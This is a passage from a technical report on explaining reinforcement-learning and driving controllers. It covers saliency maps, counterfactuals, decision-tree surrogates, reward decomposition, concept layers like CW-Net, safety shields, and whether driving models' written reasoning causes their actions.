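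Huber, Limmer and André (2021) later compared five of the methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, using 1,000 states from each of four games. They obscured the whole image, uncovered the pixels each map ranked most important first, and measured how quickly the controller's original output returned. No method did well on every version of the test. In the version that used random noise and measured the advantage of the chosen action, random maps initially beat all five methods on two of the games. Methods scored better when they hid pixels in a similar way to the test, so the scores partly measured that similarity. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity to design choices in tests on medical images.

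*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers compared controllers trained with four different algorithms, adding up the saliency over whole objects and averaging it over 50 images. In Breakout, the DQN and QR-DQN controllers had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO controllers. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the scores of the DQN and QR-DQN controllers fell, at worst to almost nothing, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the score display did not measurably affect any of the controllers. The maps had correctly predicted which controllers would fail, but the recolouring experiment was needed to show this.

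Nobody has an independent record of a trained network's true reasons, so these tests can only check an explanation's consequences. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) offers a way to test the explanation methods themselves. The paper describes a software version of the Atari console in which every step is known and gradients are available. A researcher can use a saliency method to find which part of memory produced a pixel, then check the answer against the known steps. Failing this test is a reason to distrust a method, but a method that passes could still fail on a trained network.

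### What would have changed the action?

A counterfactual state is a situation, similar to the real one, in which the controller would have acted differently. The contrastive explanations used with planners instead change the action and compare the results. An engineer can easily check a counterfactual state by giving it to the controller and seeing whether the action changes.

Finding a counterfactual state that is both realistic and simple is difficult. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests four methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme, in which a learned controller moves bikes between five stations. One method used a generative network that took about 16 hours to train and then produced each counterfactual in under a millisecond. But only 82% of its states were plausible, and the rest broke rules such as the limit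 on bikes per station. The other three methods searched through states that the simulation could reach. All of their states were plausible, but each took between 35 and 191 seconds to find. That is too slow for a safety driver, though a rover planner could accept it.

A plausible state could still differ from the original in many features. Even the method that changed the fewest altered about 12 of the controller's 38 input features on average, and the generative network altered about 26. It is hard to learn much from an explanation that the controller would have acted differently if 12 features had been different.

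An action can also have several correct counterfactual explanations. A car that braked for a pedestrian might have held its speed if the pedestrian had been further away or facing the other way, or if there had been no shadow on the road. Showing the passenger only one of these explanations directs their attention to that factor. In the bike-sharing tests, every method gave one counterfactual per state.

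### A simpler copy of the controller

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex controller. Decision trees are a popular choice because each action follows from a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an obstacle is within 25 metres. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER, which builds a tree as follows:

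1. It runs the network and records each state along with the action the network chose.
2. It draws a training sample in which states with a large value gap appear more often.
3. It trains a tree on the sample.
4. It lets the tree control the system and labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have chosen there.
5. It adds these examples to the data and returns to step 2. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best.

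The fourth step is needed because a tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't. If it drifts towards the kerb, it soon reaches positions that the network never visited, and it needs training examples that show how to recover from them.

VIPER produced trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that played Pong perfectly, using the positions of objects instead of raw pixels. In a balanced tree of that size, one decision takes about nine tests, so a person could follow a single decision but would struggle to understand the whole tree. Saulières writes that when trees imitated a Mario-playing network, deeper trees performed more like the network but were harder to interpret. Some controllers may not fit into a readable tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates the original badly also performs badly.

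Bastani and colleagues wanted a controller whose safety they could prove, so they intended the tree to replace the network. When it does, the tests in the tree cause the actions. If the network stays in control, the tree only describes it, and proving that the tree is safe does not prove that the network is.

The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is agreement, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original. For continuous actions such as steering angles, researchers often use R², the share of the variation in the controller's output that the surrogate reproduces. Bastani and colleagues proved that agreement can rank a worse policy above a better one. In a task they constructed, one policy disagrees with the expert on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, yet earns no reward, while another disagrees on a substantial share and earns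 almost the maximum. VIPER therefore gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose more reward.

Even perfect agreement between a decision tree and a network does not show that they act for the same reasons. If cyclists and shadows always appeared together in a car's recordings, a tree that brakes for cyclists would match a network that brakes for shadows in every recorded state. An engineer would see the difference only by presenting cyclists without shadows, or shadows without cyclists, as in the railway bridge example.

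### What did the controller gain and give up?

Designers often build a reward from several parts, such as safety, progress and comfort. Reward decomposition keeps these parts separate. The controller learns a Q value for each and chooses the action with the highest total. Saulières illustrates the approach with 2019 work by Juozapaitis and colleagues.

Suppose a car has to choose between braking and continuing at the same speed:

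| | Safety | Progress | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −1 | −4 | −2 | −7 |
| Continue | −9 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| **Advantage of braking** | **+8** | **−4** | **−2** | **+2** |

Braking scores 2 higher overall. Its gain of 8 in safety outweighs the combined loss of 6 in progress and comfort, so safety alone is a sufficient reason to brake. When the score has many parts, a program can look for the smallest set of gains that outweighs all the losses and leave the other gains out of the explanation.

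The length of the explanation depends on how the designer divided the reward. Suppose the designer had split safety into collision risk, with an advantage of 5, and traffic law, with an advantage of 3. The car would behave the same way, and braking would still win by 2, but neither gain alone would outweigh the loss of 6, so the explanation would need both.

The numbers are also only the controller's estimates. If its safety estimate for continuing had been −6 instead of −9, continuing would have scored highest, by a margin of 1. And the table does not show what in the scene produced the −9. In the railway bridge example, "braked for safety" would be true even though the car was responding to a shadow. An engineer would need an attribution or an intervention test to identify the shadow as the cause.

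Reward decomposition gives a faithful, though incomplete, explanation when the controller chooses by adding up the parts. Engineers can also estimate the parts afterwards for a controller that learned only a single total, but that explanation is fully post-hoc, and the estimated parts may not add up to the values the controller used.

### Which moments should a person see?

The methods described so far mostly explain single actions, but someone deciding whether to rely on a controller needs a sense of how it behaves in general. A policy summary provides this by showing a few moments from a long recording. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, picks the states with the largest gap between the estimated values of the best and worst actions. The same paper's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also requires the chosen states to differ from one another.

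The requirement for variety mattered when Huber and colleagues chose ten states to represent 1,000 from a Pac-Man game. They checked whether different saliency settings ranked in the same order on each set of ten as on the full 1,000. With a weak requirement, the selected states reproduced that ranking less well than ten chosen at random, and they did well only when the requirement was very strict. This is probably because a game's most critical moments resemble one another, so a summary can show much the same narrow escape several times.

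A more serious problem is that the value gap comes from the controller's own estimates. If a controller has never learned that black ice is dangerous, it will estimate a similar return for every action on an icy road. The gap will be small, so the summary will leave out the icy road, even though a safety driver most needs to see that clip.

Other methods measure importance by changing the controller's actions. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes StateMask, which trains a second network to replace the controller's actions with random ones at as many moments as possible without changing the final reward much. The critical moments are those where it can't replace the action. This is closer to an intervention test, but the random actions have to be run in a simulator, and the quality of the result depends on the quality of the reward.

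In *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, Hamm (2026) showed 26 participants three kinds of explanation, including a map of which action an air traffic agent would choose across a range of situations. Their understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task. These figures do not measure whether the explanations were faithful to how the agent chose its actions.

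### Turning the numbers into sentences

Most people would rather read a paragraph than a table of attributions, so some developers now have a language model turn the output of these methods into prose. The idea goes back to work Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues began publishing in 2017. They recorded people thinking aloud while playing the video game Frogger, and trained a network to produce similar remarks about a program's moves. They called this "rationalization", because the remarks were what a person might have said about the same move and did not have to reflect how the program had chosen it.

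Current systems start from more information about the controller. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) describes a system that samples a controller's actions in many states and fits a surrogate made of "if–then" rules to them. To explain behaviour around a particular state, the system can also simulate the machine under the controller and under the surrogate, then adjust the surrogate until the two runs match more closely. A language model (GPT-5.2 in the main example) then turns the rules and the importance of each input into a report.

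Yin and colleagues tested the surrogate on a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. They compared it with existing attribution methods in 100 regions on each of four maps. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the importance a method gives each feature and that feature's approximate effect on the output, so a perfect score would be 1.

| Method | Faithfulness (range across four maps) | R² of the surrogate |
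|---|---|---|
| XCF | 0.609–0.665 | 0.743–0.802 |
| SHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 0.540–0.590 | n/a |
| LIME (a local linear surrogate) | 0.452–0.519 | 0.235–0.294 |

XCF did best on every map, although on one of them its lead over SHAP was only 0.019, much smaller than the variation between regions. Its surrogate still did not account for 20% to 26% of the variation in the robot's turning. The surrogate also simplified the decision by replacing the controller's 14 inputs with five features that the researchers calculated from them, including the distance to the nearest obstacle. It predicted only the size of the difference between the two wheel speeds, so the explanation covered how sharply the robot turned but not in which direction.

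These scores apply to the material given to the language model, and the sentences it writes can add errors of their own. The published example concerns a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart. According to the rules, the force has the same sign as the pendulum's direction of rotation. GPT-5.2 wrote that the controller opposes the pendulum's motion to bring it back upright. This is probably correct, since pushing a cart in the direction its pendulum is falling moves the cart back underneath it. But the rules don't include the physics or the purpose, so the model must have taken them from its general knowledge or from background notes in the prompt.

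Another sentence in the same report looks wrong. When the pendulum is barely rotating, the rules give a force with the same sign as its lean. According to the report, the controller is "pushing right or left" as the pendulum leans "negatively or positively". If positive means right, as it usually does, this reverses both directions. Because the paragraph is fluent, an operator would have no reason to doubt it.

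An explanation written from a car's log can add even more unsupported detail. Suppose the log records an object near the kerb, a detection score of 0.8 and a brake command. A language model might write, "The car slowed down because a cyclist was about to pull out." The log did not record that the object was a cyclist or that it caused the braking, and the controller may never have predicted anyone's movements. People make similar additions, such as the phrase "heightened awareness" in the no-fly zone study.

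Checking that an explanation carries enough information does not show that it is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method that describes a language model's internal states in words and then tests whether a program can recover the state from the description. The paper argues that a description can pass this test and still be false. The same could happen with a car that displayed "braking for cyclist" whenever a shadow triggered the brakes, and at no other time. An engineer who knew the pattern could always work out the cause from the message, even though the message would always be false.

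One safeguard is to restrict what the language model may add. XCF's optional question-answering program has instructions to use only the report, which should reduce inventions, but the program would still repeat any mistake in the report. A stronger safeguard is to treat each causal sentence as a prediction about the original controller and check it with an intervention test. Controllers that write their own reasoning before they act need a similar test, even though no second system is describing them.

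### When is an approximate explanation good enough?

An explanation often does not have to be perfect to be useful for debugging. An engineer who uses a saliency map to decide what to test next may find a real fault if the map is right, and loses only some time if it is wrong. Beylier and colleagues used their maps in this way. The maps highlighted the bricks, and the researchers then changed the bricks' colour. A rough surrogate can also reveal a fault that affects thousands of ordinary states, such as a robot turning too sharply near every obstacle.

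The argument fails when someone uses the explanation to decide that no more testing is needed. Suppose a car's recording contains 100,000 states, of which 600 call for emergency braking. A decision tree that matches the network everywhere except in those 600 states has 99.4% agreement, but an engineer who studied it would learn nothing about how the network decides to brake in an emergency.

Weighting the states by their value gap reveals the problem. With the gaps from the earlier braking example, 880 for the pedestrian and 15 for the clear road, the tree's score falls from 99.4% to about 74%. The weighting helps only if the gaps are accurate, and they are least likely to be accurate in rare situations such as emergencies.

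There may also be far fewer emergencies than recorded states. At ten states per second, 600 states cover one minute of driving, or perhaps 20 emergencies lasting three seconds each. Even if the tree matched the network in all 20, it could still disagree with the network in up to 14% of emergencies, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 300 separate emergencies with no disagreements. That many would take a long time to occur in ordinary driving, so engineers have to create them in a simulator. They can then run intervention tests on the network itself, so they no longer have to rely on the tree in the cases where an error would be most dangerous.

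## Can the explanation be made part of the decision itself?

Engineers can try to avoid relying on post-hoc explanations by building the controller so that every decision passes through something a person can read. One way is to put a concept layer inside the network, in which each unit stands for a named concept such as "close to cyclist". Another is to leave the network unchanged and add a shield, a separate component that blocks any action it computes to be unsafe. Either way, the guarantee covers only one step between the sensors and the brakes, so an explanation can describe that step accurately and still leave out why the machine acted.

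### A concept layer in a self-driving car

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the self-driving car company Motional built a concept layer called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) into the planner of a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described an early version, and the journal *Nature* published the final one in September 2026.

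Motional's planner is a learned controller. It turns data from cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into an internal summary of the scene, gives each of a set of possible paths a score, and picks the path with the highest score. CW-Net changes only the end of this process:

1. The researchers freeze the planner, so that its existing weights stay as they are.
2. They remove its final scoring layer and put the concept layer in its place.
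3. They add a new scoring layer, which receives the values of the concepts and nothing else.

The choice of path can then be written as

chosen path = the path τ with the highest g(c(s, τ))

Here s is the scene, c(s, τ) is the list of concept values for that scene and path, and g is the new scoring layer.

During training, the concept layer learns to match labels, and the system learns to copy the original planner's choices so that the car drives as it did before. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers used 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

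Suppose the new scoring layer multiplies "approaching stopped vehicle" by −10, "close to cyclist" by −8 and "standing still" by −4, then adds up the results.

| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Standing still | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | −14.6 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 | −10.6 |

The car stops because stopping scores 4 higher than keeping going. If an engineer lowers the stopped-vehicle value from 0.9 to 0.1, the score for keeping going rises to −6.6 and the car drives on, so the stopped-vehicle concept caused the stop. Setting both cyclist values to zero raises both scores by 5.6, so the car still stops.

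In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) describes a dashboard of the concepts behind the car's decisions and writes that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered it. If the car stops while the dashboard shows "close to cyclist" at 0.7, a passenger would reasonably think that the cyclist had something to do with the stop. But a high value shows only that a unit is active. To show that the concept mattered, the display would have to compare how much each concept contributed to the chosen path and to the best alternative.

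### Three tests on the track

The researchers tested the car on a private track with a safety driver. In one test it kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. CW-Net's explanation was a stopped vehicle, although there wasn't one. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov writes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle based on its training data.

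The intervention test of removing the cone showed that the car did not need the cone to stop, but not that the stopped-vehicle unit was responsible. An engineer could check that by keeping the scene unchanged and lowering the unit's value, which is easy with a concept layer and nearly impossible with an ordinary network. Even then, nobody would know what had activated the unit on an empty stretch of track. Training data may explain how the unit came to make such mistakes, but finding what triggered this one would take the same attribution methods and scene changes that engineers use on any other network.

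In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the value for "close to cyclist" was low. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* sets out what later analysis found:

| Part of the car | What it did |
|---|---|
| Perception system | Detected the cyclist |
| Planner | Had no input for cyclists, so it chose unsafe paths |
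| CW-Net display | Showed a low value for "close to cyclist" |
| Backup braking system | Overrode the planner and stopped the car |

The low value accurately reflected the planner, which was ignoring the cyclist. But the backup system stopped the car, and CW-Net has no access to that system, so the display could not show why the car had stopped. A low value could also have meant that no cyclist was near or that the sensors had missed one, and it took an investigation to rule these out.

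The display was still useful. The driver became more careful around the cyclist before anyone knew about the backup system. As MIT News points out, a driver who knows of such a gap can slow down or take over sooner. Without the display, each successful stop would have been another reason to trust a planner that could not detect cyclists. To decide whether to rely on the car, the driver only needed to learn that the obvious reason for its stops was wrong.

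The remaining test, which involved parked cars, is weaker evidence for the central claim. In the 2024 version, Kenny and colleagues note that they ran it with a variant of CW-Net that computed the concepts alongside the decision, so the concepts did not determine it. The explanations in that test were therefore closer to post-hoc ones. The researchers dropped a fourth test because they found that the car had braked because of its trajectory generator, which proposes paths, and not because of the concept. If every proposed path involves braking, the car will brake however the scoring layer ranks them.

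So the claim of causal faithfulness should be narrower than Motional's. In the main design, the concept values alone determine which proposed path the planner picks, but not which paths are proposed or whether another system overrides the choice.

### What the online studies measured

The 2024 version included an online study in which 120 people rated their agreement with the safety driver's mistaken belief about the car. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them, so the explanations weakened the false belief. A harder study would include cases in which the driver is right and the display is wrong, because explanations that led people to abandon true beliefs would also be dangerous.

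The final version has different studies. According to The Rundown, one included nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another included 99 people after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. The larger study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas to compare concept explanations with information about speed and steering. People who saw the concepts were better at predicting what the car would do, including during surprising events.

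However, a person, not the planner, was driving the car when Motional made those recordings, so the concepts on the screen cannot have caused the movements that followed. They may have helped by drawing attention to something in the scene that would also matter to a human driver, such as a stopped vehicle ahead. This benefit is real, but it would be the same if the display had no connection to the planner's choices, so the result is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

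The researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited set of situations. Nobody has yet shown that it prevents crashes. The researchers also found that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display.

### When a unit carries more than its label

A concept layer guarantees that the units cause the choice, but a unit may also carry information that its label does not mention, which researchers call concept leakage.

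The two training targets make this likely. Suppose the original planner brakes at shadows, as in the railway bridge example, and none of the concepts stands for a shadow. The new scoring layer has to copy the braking, but it receives only concept values. The system can raise "close to cyclist" from 0.02 to 0.05 whenever there is a shadow on the path ahead. With the usual error measure for yes-or-no labels, this raises the penalty for a scene without a cyclist only from 0.02 to 0.05, compared with about 3 for a confident mistake (a value of 0.95). If the scoring layer then multiplies the concept value by −200, the change lowers the path's score by 6, which is more than enough to make the car brake.

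The display would show "close to cyclist" as low in both cases. If an engineer forced the unit to zero, the car would no longer brake, and the engineer might conclude that the planner had detected a cyclist. But this intervention tests only whether the unit causes the braking. To check the label, the engineer would have to change the scene and see whether the unit responds to a cyclist but not to a shadow.

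Leakage happens in practice. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that the units in such models encode information beyond their named concepts, and that the natural remedies do not fully work. One remedy, rounding each unit to 0 or 1, would remove the difference between 0.02 and 0.05. But ten rounded units have 1,024 possible combinations, and training can still turn a combination that rarely occurs on the road into a code for something else. Rounding also discards the network's uncertainty, so a 45% chance of a cyclist becomes "no cyclist", which is a poor basis for deciding whether to brake.

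The figures in the 2024 version are consistent with leakage in CW-Net. The concept layer had an F1 score of 0.31. F1 combines the share of a unit's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 scenes. A unit that raises 100 alarms and is right about 31 of them has an F1 of 0.31, even though it gives the right answer in 98.6% of scenes. The new scoring layer ranked paths with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.95. It is surprising that a layer that identifies its concepts so poorly supplies almost everything needed to rank the paths.

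There are also harmless explanations. A few common concepts might be accurate and determine most decisions, while rare ones lower the concept score. Most driving decisions are also easy, so high accuracy on them may not require much information. An engineer could test for this by replacing the concept layer's values with the correct labels and running the scoring layer again. If the scoring layer relies on the named concepts, its accuracy should hold steady or improve. If its accuracy collapses, it was using something else.

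The final version was trained on far more data than most academic systems have, and MIT News reports that this lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The Rundown notes that the published validation results still contain concept classification errors. For an operator, these errors are a different problem from leakage. If the planner brakes because it wrongly registers a stopped vehicle, "approaching stopped vehicle" is a faithful explanation of a mistake. With leakage, the planner might register a shadow through the cyclist unit, which would make the explanation itself false.

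### How a shield decides what to block

The backup system in Motional's car could overrule the planner, which is also what a shield does. A shield's decisions can be much easier to explain than a network's, because engineers compute them from a written model, like those used in planning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the method to reinforcement learning in 2018. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a later version that allows for some risk. It works as follows:

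1. Engineers write a simplified model of the world that covers only what matters for safety, along with a rule such as "never hit another vehicle". The model gives the probability of each possible next state after each action.
2. A program computes the risk of every state. This is the lowest probability of breaking the rule within the next h steps that any policy could achieve from there.
3. It computes the risk of each action by averaging the risks of the states that might follow, weighted by how likely they are.
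4. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold, ε, that the engineers have chosen.
5. While the machine is running, the shield gives the learned controller a list of allowed actions, and the controller picks one of them.

In symbols, the third step is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

where P gives the probability of each next state s′, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose that holding speed leads to an open road 90% of the time, with no risk, and 10% of the time to a position from which even the best driving ends in a crash 60% of the time. The risk of holding speed is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. With a threshold of 5%, the shield blocks it.

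Rieder and colleagues sort states into four categories. A state is *safe* if every action is within the threshold, *critical* if some actions are and some are not, *dangerous* if none are, and *unsafe* if the machine has already broken the rule. In a dangerous state the shield allows only the least risky action. Applied to the braking example from the start of the report, with a threshold of 5%, the categories come out like this:

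| Risk of collision | Pedestrian steps out | Clear road ahead | Collision certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Brake gently | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Brake hard | 1% | 0.5% | 100% |
| **Category** | **Critical** | **Safe** | **Dangerous** |
| **Allowed** | **Brake hard** | **Anything** | **Anything (all equal)** |

Unlike the value gap, the shield's categories rank a collision that is certain to happen as more serious than a clear road. But the shield still allows the car to hold its speed, because it enforces only the rule its designers wrote, and the rule, like the reward in that example, doesn't account for the speed of impact.

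The classification of a state also depends on the threshold. If the engineers set it to zero, the pedestrian state becomes dangerous, because even hard braking carries a 1% risk. The clear road becomes critical, because hard braking there carries a 0.5% risk and the shield now blocks it.

A machine with a 5% threshold can also break the rule in more than 5% of its runs. The calculation assumes that the controller will take the safest available action at every later step, but a controller under a shield may take any allowed action. Suppose a shortcut carries a 5% risk of a crash each time and there is a safe way round. The shield allows the shortcut every time, and a controller that takes it 20 times in one run has a 64% chance of crashing at least once. An operator who sees "risk within limit" 20 times could easily miss the accumulated risk.

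### Explaining the shield

A finished shield is usually a lookup table that lists the allowed actions for every state. The table is exact, but nobody can read it. For a simulated three-lane motorway where the car could change speed, it had 232,216 entries. Rieder and colleagues replace the table with three levels of trees for human readers.

Suppose a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the operator asks why the car may not hold its speed. The level 1 tree sorts states by risk and classifies this one as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The level 2 tree covers only critical states and gives the allowed actions. Here, only braking is allowed because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away; at a greater distance, the car could have held its speed. If the operator asks for more, a level 3 tree shows that holding speed would move the car to position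 5, where even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

To build the level 3 tree, a program assumes that the car takes the forbidden action once and the safest available action from then on. It collects the most likely ways of failing until their combined probability passes the threshold. In one test, an agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, with a 5% chance of slipping in the wrong direction on each move and a threshold of 7.5%. The tree for one forbidden move north contained failures with a total probability of 8%. This is enough to justify the block, but the full risk may be higher, since the program stops collecting failures once it passes the threshold.

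When a shield blocks an action, the calculation that caused the block both explains and justifies it. The level 3 tree shows part of that calculation. The trees at the other two levels are more like surrogates, because "less than 5 metres" summarises the shield's table but did not produce it. But the level 1 tree matches the original in every state of the model, unlike most surrogates of a neural network.

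The motorway tests required the car to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles and allowed no risk at all. In the taxiing tests, the controller had to keep an aircraft within 0.8 metres of the centreline and within 20° of the right heading. Rieder and colleagues measured size as the number of entries in the table or nodes in the tree:

| Task | Lookup table | One single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree (average) |
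|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The paper's main result is that the trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. Most of that reduction comes from using a tree rather than from splitting it into levels. On the hardest motorway task, a single tree is 418 times smaller than the table, and splitting it reduces the number of nodes to read from 555 to about 102. On three of the six tasks, the two levels together are slightly larger than the single tree. Splitting is worthwhile when the shield is complicated, and it also lets the operator stop after the first level.

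The trees are small partly because the researchers supplied useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole or vehicle. With raw coordinates alone, a tree would need many more tests to describe the same region. The paper leaves to future work both finding such quantities automatically and studying whether people understand the trees; so far, the evidence that they are readable is their node count.

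Computing a shield for the motorway took between 0.1 and 50 seconds on a laptop, and learning a tree took between 1.3 and 17.4 seconds. On the frozen lake, the largest shield took 15.4 seconds and each tree took about 2 seconds. A safety driver who has 1.3 seconds before the car must brake cannot wait for these computations. But a level 2 tree depends only on the group of states it covers, so engineers could prepare all the level 2 trees in advance and leave for later only the level 3 trees, which investigators need more than drivers do.

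The explanation covers only what the controller was not allowed to do. In a safe state, the shield allows every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. In a critical state with several allowed actions, it explains why the car did not accelerate but not why it changed lanes instead of braking. Even when the shield allows only one action, the explanation may be incomplete, because the controller might have chosen that action anyway. An engineer can check by recording what the controller would have done without the shield. If that matches the allowed action in every emergency, the controller may have learned to brake. If the shield intervenes every time, the operator, like Motional's driver, is watching a safe stop that the main controller did not choose.

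All of this also depends on the simplified model. If the model leaves out cyclists, the shield will classify a road with a cyclist on it as safe, and the level 1 tree will show clearly and accurately why. The layered trees at least make the omission possible to notice. A person who reads nine nodes about distances to vehicles can see that none of them concerns cyclists, but would not notice this in a table with thousands of rows.

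### Do readable controllers perform worse?

Making CW-Net pass its decisions through a few readable quantities had almost no measured effect on its driving, even though it left the controller with less information to work with. Tomov reports a difference in driving capability of less than 1%. In the 2024 version, Kenny and colleagues compared CW-Net with the original planner and found two slightly larger gaps, of 1.1% to 1.3%, both in CW-Net's favour.

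These figures are weak evidence about readable controllers in general, because CW-Net makes only the last step readable. The frozen network still does the difficult work of interpreting the scene. Replacing a whole controller with a decision tree demands much more and involves the familiar trade-off between the tree's performance and its size. CW-Net's target was also modest. It learned to copy an earlier experimental planner that Motional used, including what Tomov calls notable gaps. The average difference was below 1%, but the difference in emergencies could have been larger.

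The lack of any drop in driving performance may even be a reason for suspicion. If the original planner relied on facts that none of the concepts covers, a concept layer that passed on only what its labels describe should make the car drive differently. When the car drives just as before, either the concepts cover everything that mattered or the units are also passing on information their labels don't describe. Adding concepts makes the first explanation more likely, but it also gives the driver more numbers that could carry unlabeled information. The test with correct labels would help to separate the two explanations. It would also give a better estimate of how much performance is lost by making the planner readable, because it would measure how well the car drives on the named concepts alone.

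A shield leaves the learned controller unchanged, so it reduces performance only when it blocks an action that would have been fine. This happens more often with a cautious model or a very low threshold, such as the zero threshold that forbids hard braking on a clear road. Rieder and colleagues argue that their method preserves performance because the learned controller still makes the decisions. The trees cannot slow the controller down, since they only describe an existing shield. The experiments measure the size of the trees and the time needed to compute them, but not how much reward is lost by using the shields.

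## Do the reasons a system gives in words cause its actions?

A vision-language-action model for driving, or driving VLA, takes camera images, writes a short piece of reasoning such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then outputs a path for the car to follow. Although the model writes the reasoning first, nothing guarantees that the reasoning determines the path. CW-Net's concept values did determine which path the planner picked, because the scoring layer received nothing else. In 2026, several research groups tested whether a driving VLA's written reasoning causes the path it outputs.

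### From images to a sentence to a path

Much of this testing has used Alpamayo, a family of models that NVIDIA has released for download. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Alpamayo-R1*, introduced the first version, which writes a single sentence called a chain of causation. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same design but more training, including reinforcement learning meant to make the path agree with the sentence. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, describe the main parts, which work together like this:

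1. The model receives recent frames from the car's cameras and a record of the car's own recent motion (its speed history).
2. A vision-language model turns these into internal values and writes the sentence, one word or piece of a word at a time.
3. A separate path generator starts from random noise and refines it, in several steps, into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. It can draw on the internal values for the images, the speed history and the sentence.
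4. The car follows the start of the path, and the model plans again from new images.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, write the process as two random draws:

c ~ p(c | x)

a ~ p(a | c, x)

Here x is everything the model receives, c is its reasoning and a is the path. Because x also appears in the second line, the images and the speed history can affect the path without passing through the reasoning. The path generator could even ignore c, and the reasoning would still usually match the path because both come from the same images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, calls this kind of after-the-fact rationalisation the core risk of models that describe a scene in words before acting.

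Other designs also let the input affect the action without going through the stated reasons. AutoVLA generates its reasoning and its path as a single sequence of tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. ORION answers three questions, about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision, and then plans from a summary of everything it has processed.

Causal mediation analysis divides a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. Suppose an engineer can set the images and the sentence separately, and records how far the car plans to travel in the next three seconds.

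| Images | Sentence: "road clear" | Sentence: "stop for pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 30 m | 27 m |
| Pedestrian ahead | 12 m | 10 m |

In normal use the sentence matches the images, so the pedestrian shortens the path from 30 metres to 10. If the engineer shows the pedestrian but forces the sentence to stay at "road clear", the path still falls to 12 metres. So 18 of the 20 metres go around the sentence, and only 2 go through it. (Changing the sentence first would credit it with 3 metres, because the two influences interact.)

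The sentence in this example has little effect on the car's speed, but it correctly explains why the car slows down, because the car would have driven on without the pedestrian. A sentence can name the right cause of an action without being a cause itself. But the design doesn't guarantee that the sentence is right, and the same model could write "pedestrian" while braking for a shadow. Engineers therefore need to edit the sentence while keeping the images fixed to see whether the path changes, and also edit the images to see whether the sentence and the path both change.

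### Editing the model's own reasoning

Manalu and colleagues did both with four driving VLAs in October 2026. In the first experiment, each model wrote its reasoning as usual. The researchers then replaced the text and had the model produce a new path from the same images, speed history and random seed. They measured the average distance between matching points on the new and original paths.

A network can react to a change of wording even when the meaning stays the same, such as "halt" in place of "stop". The researchers therefore had a language model paraphrase each piece of reasoning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

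effect of an edit = (shift after the edit) − (shift after a paraphrase)

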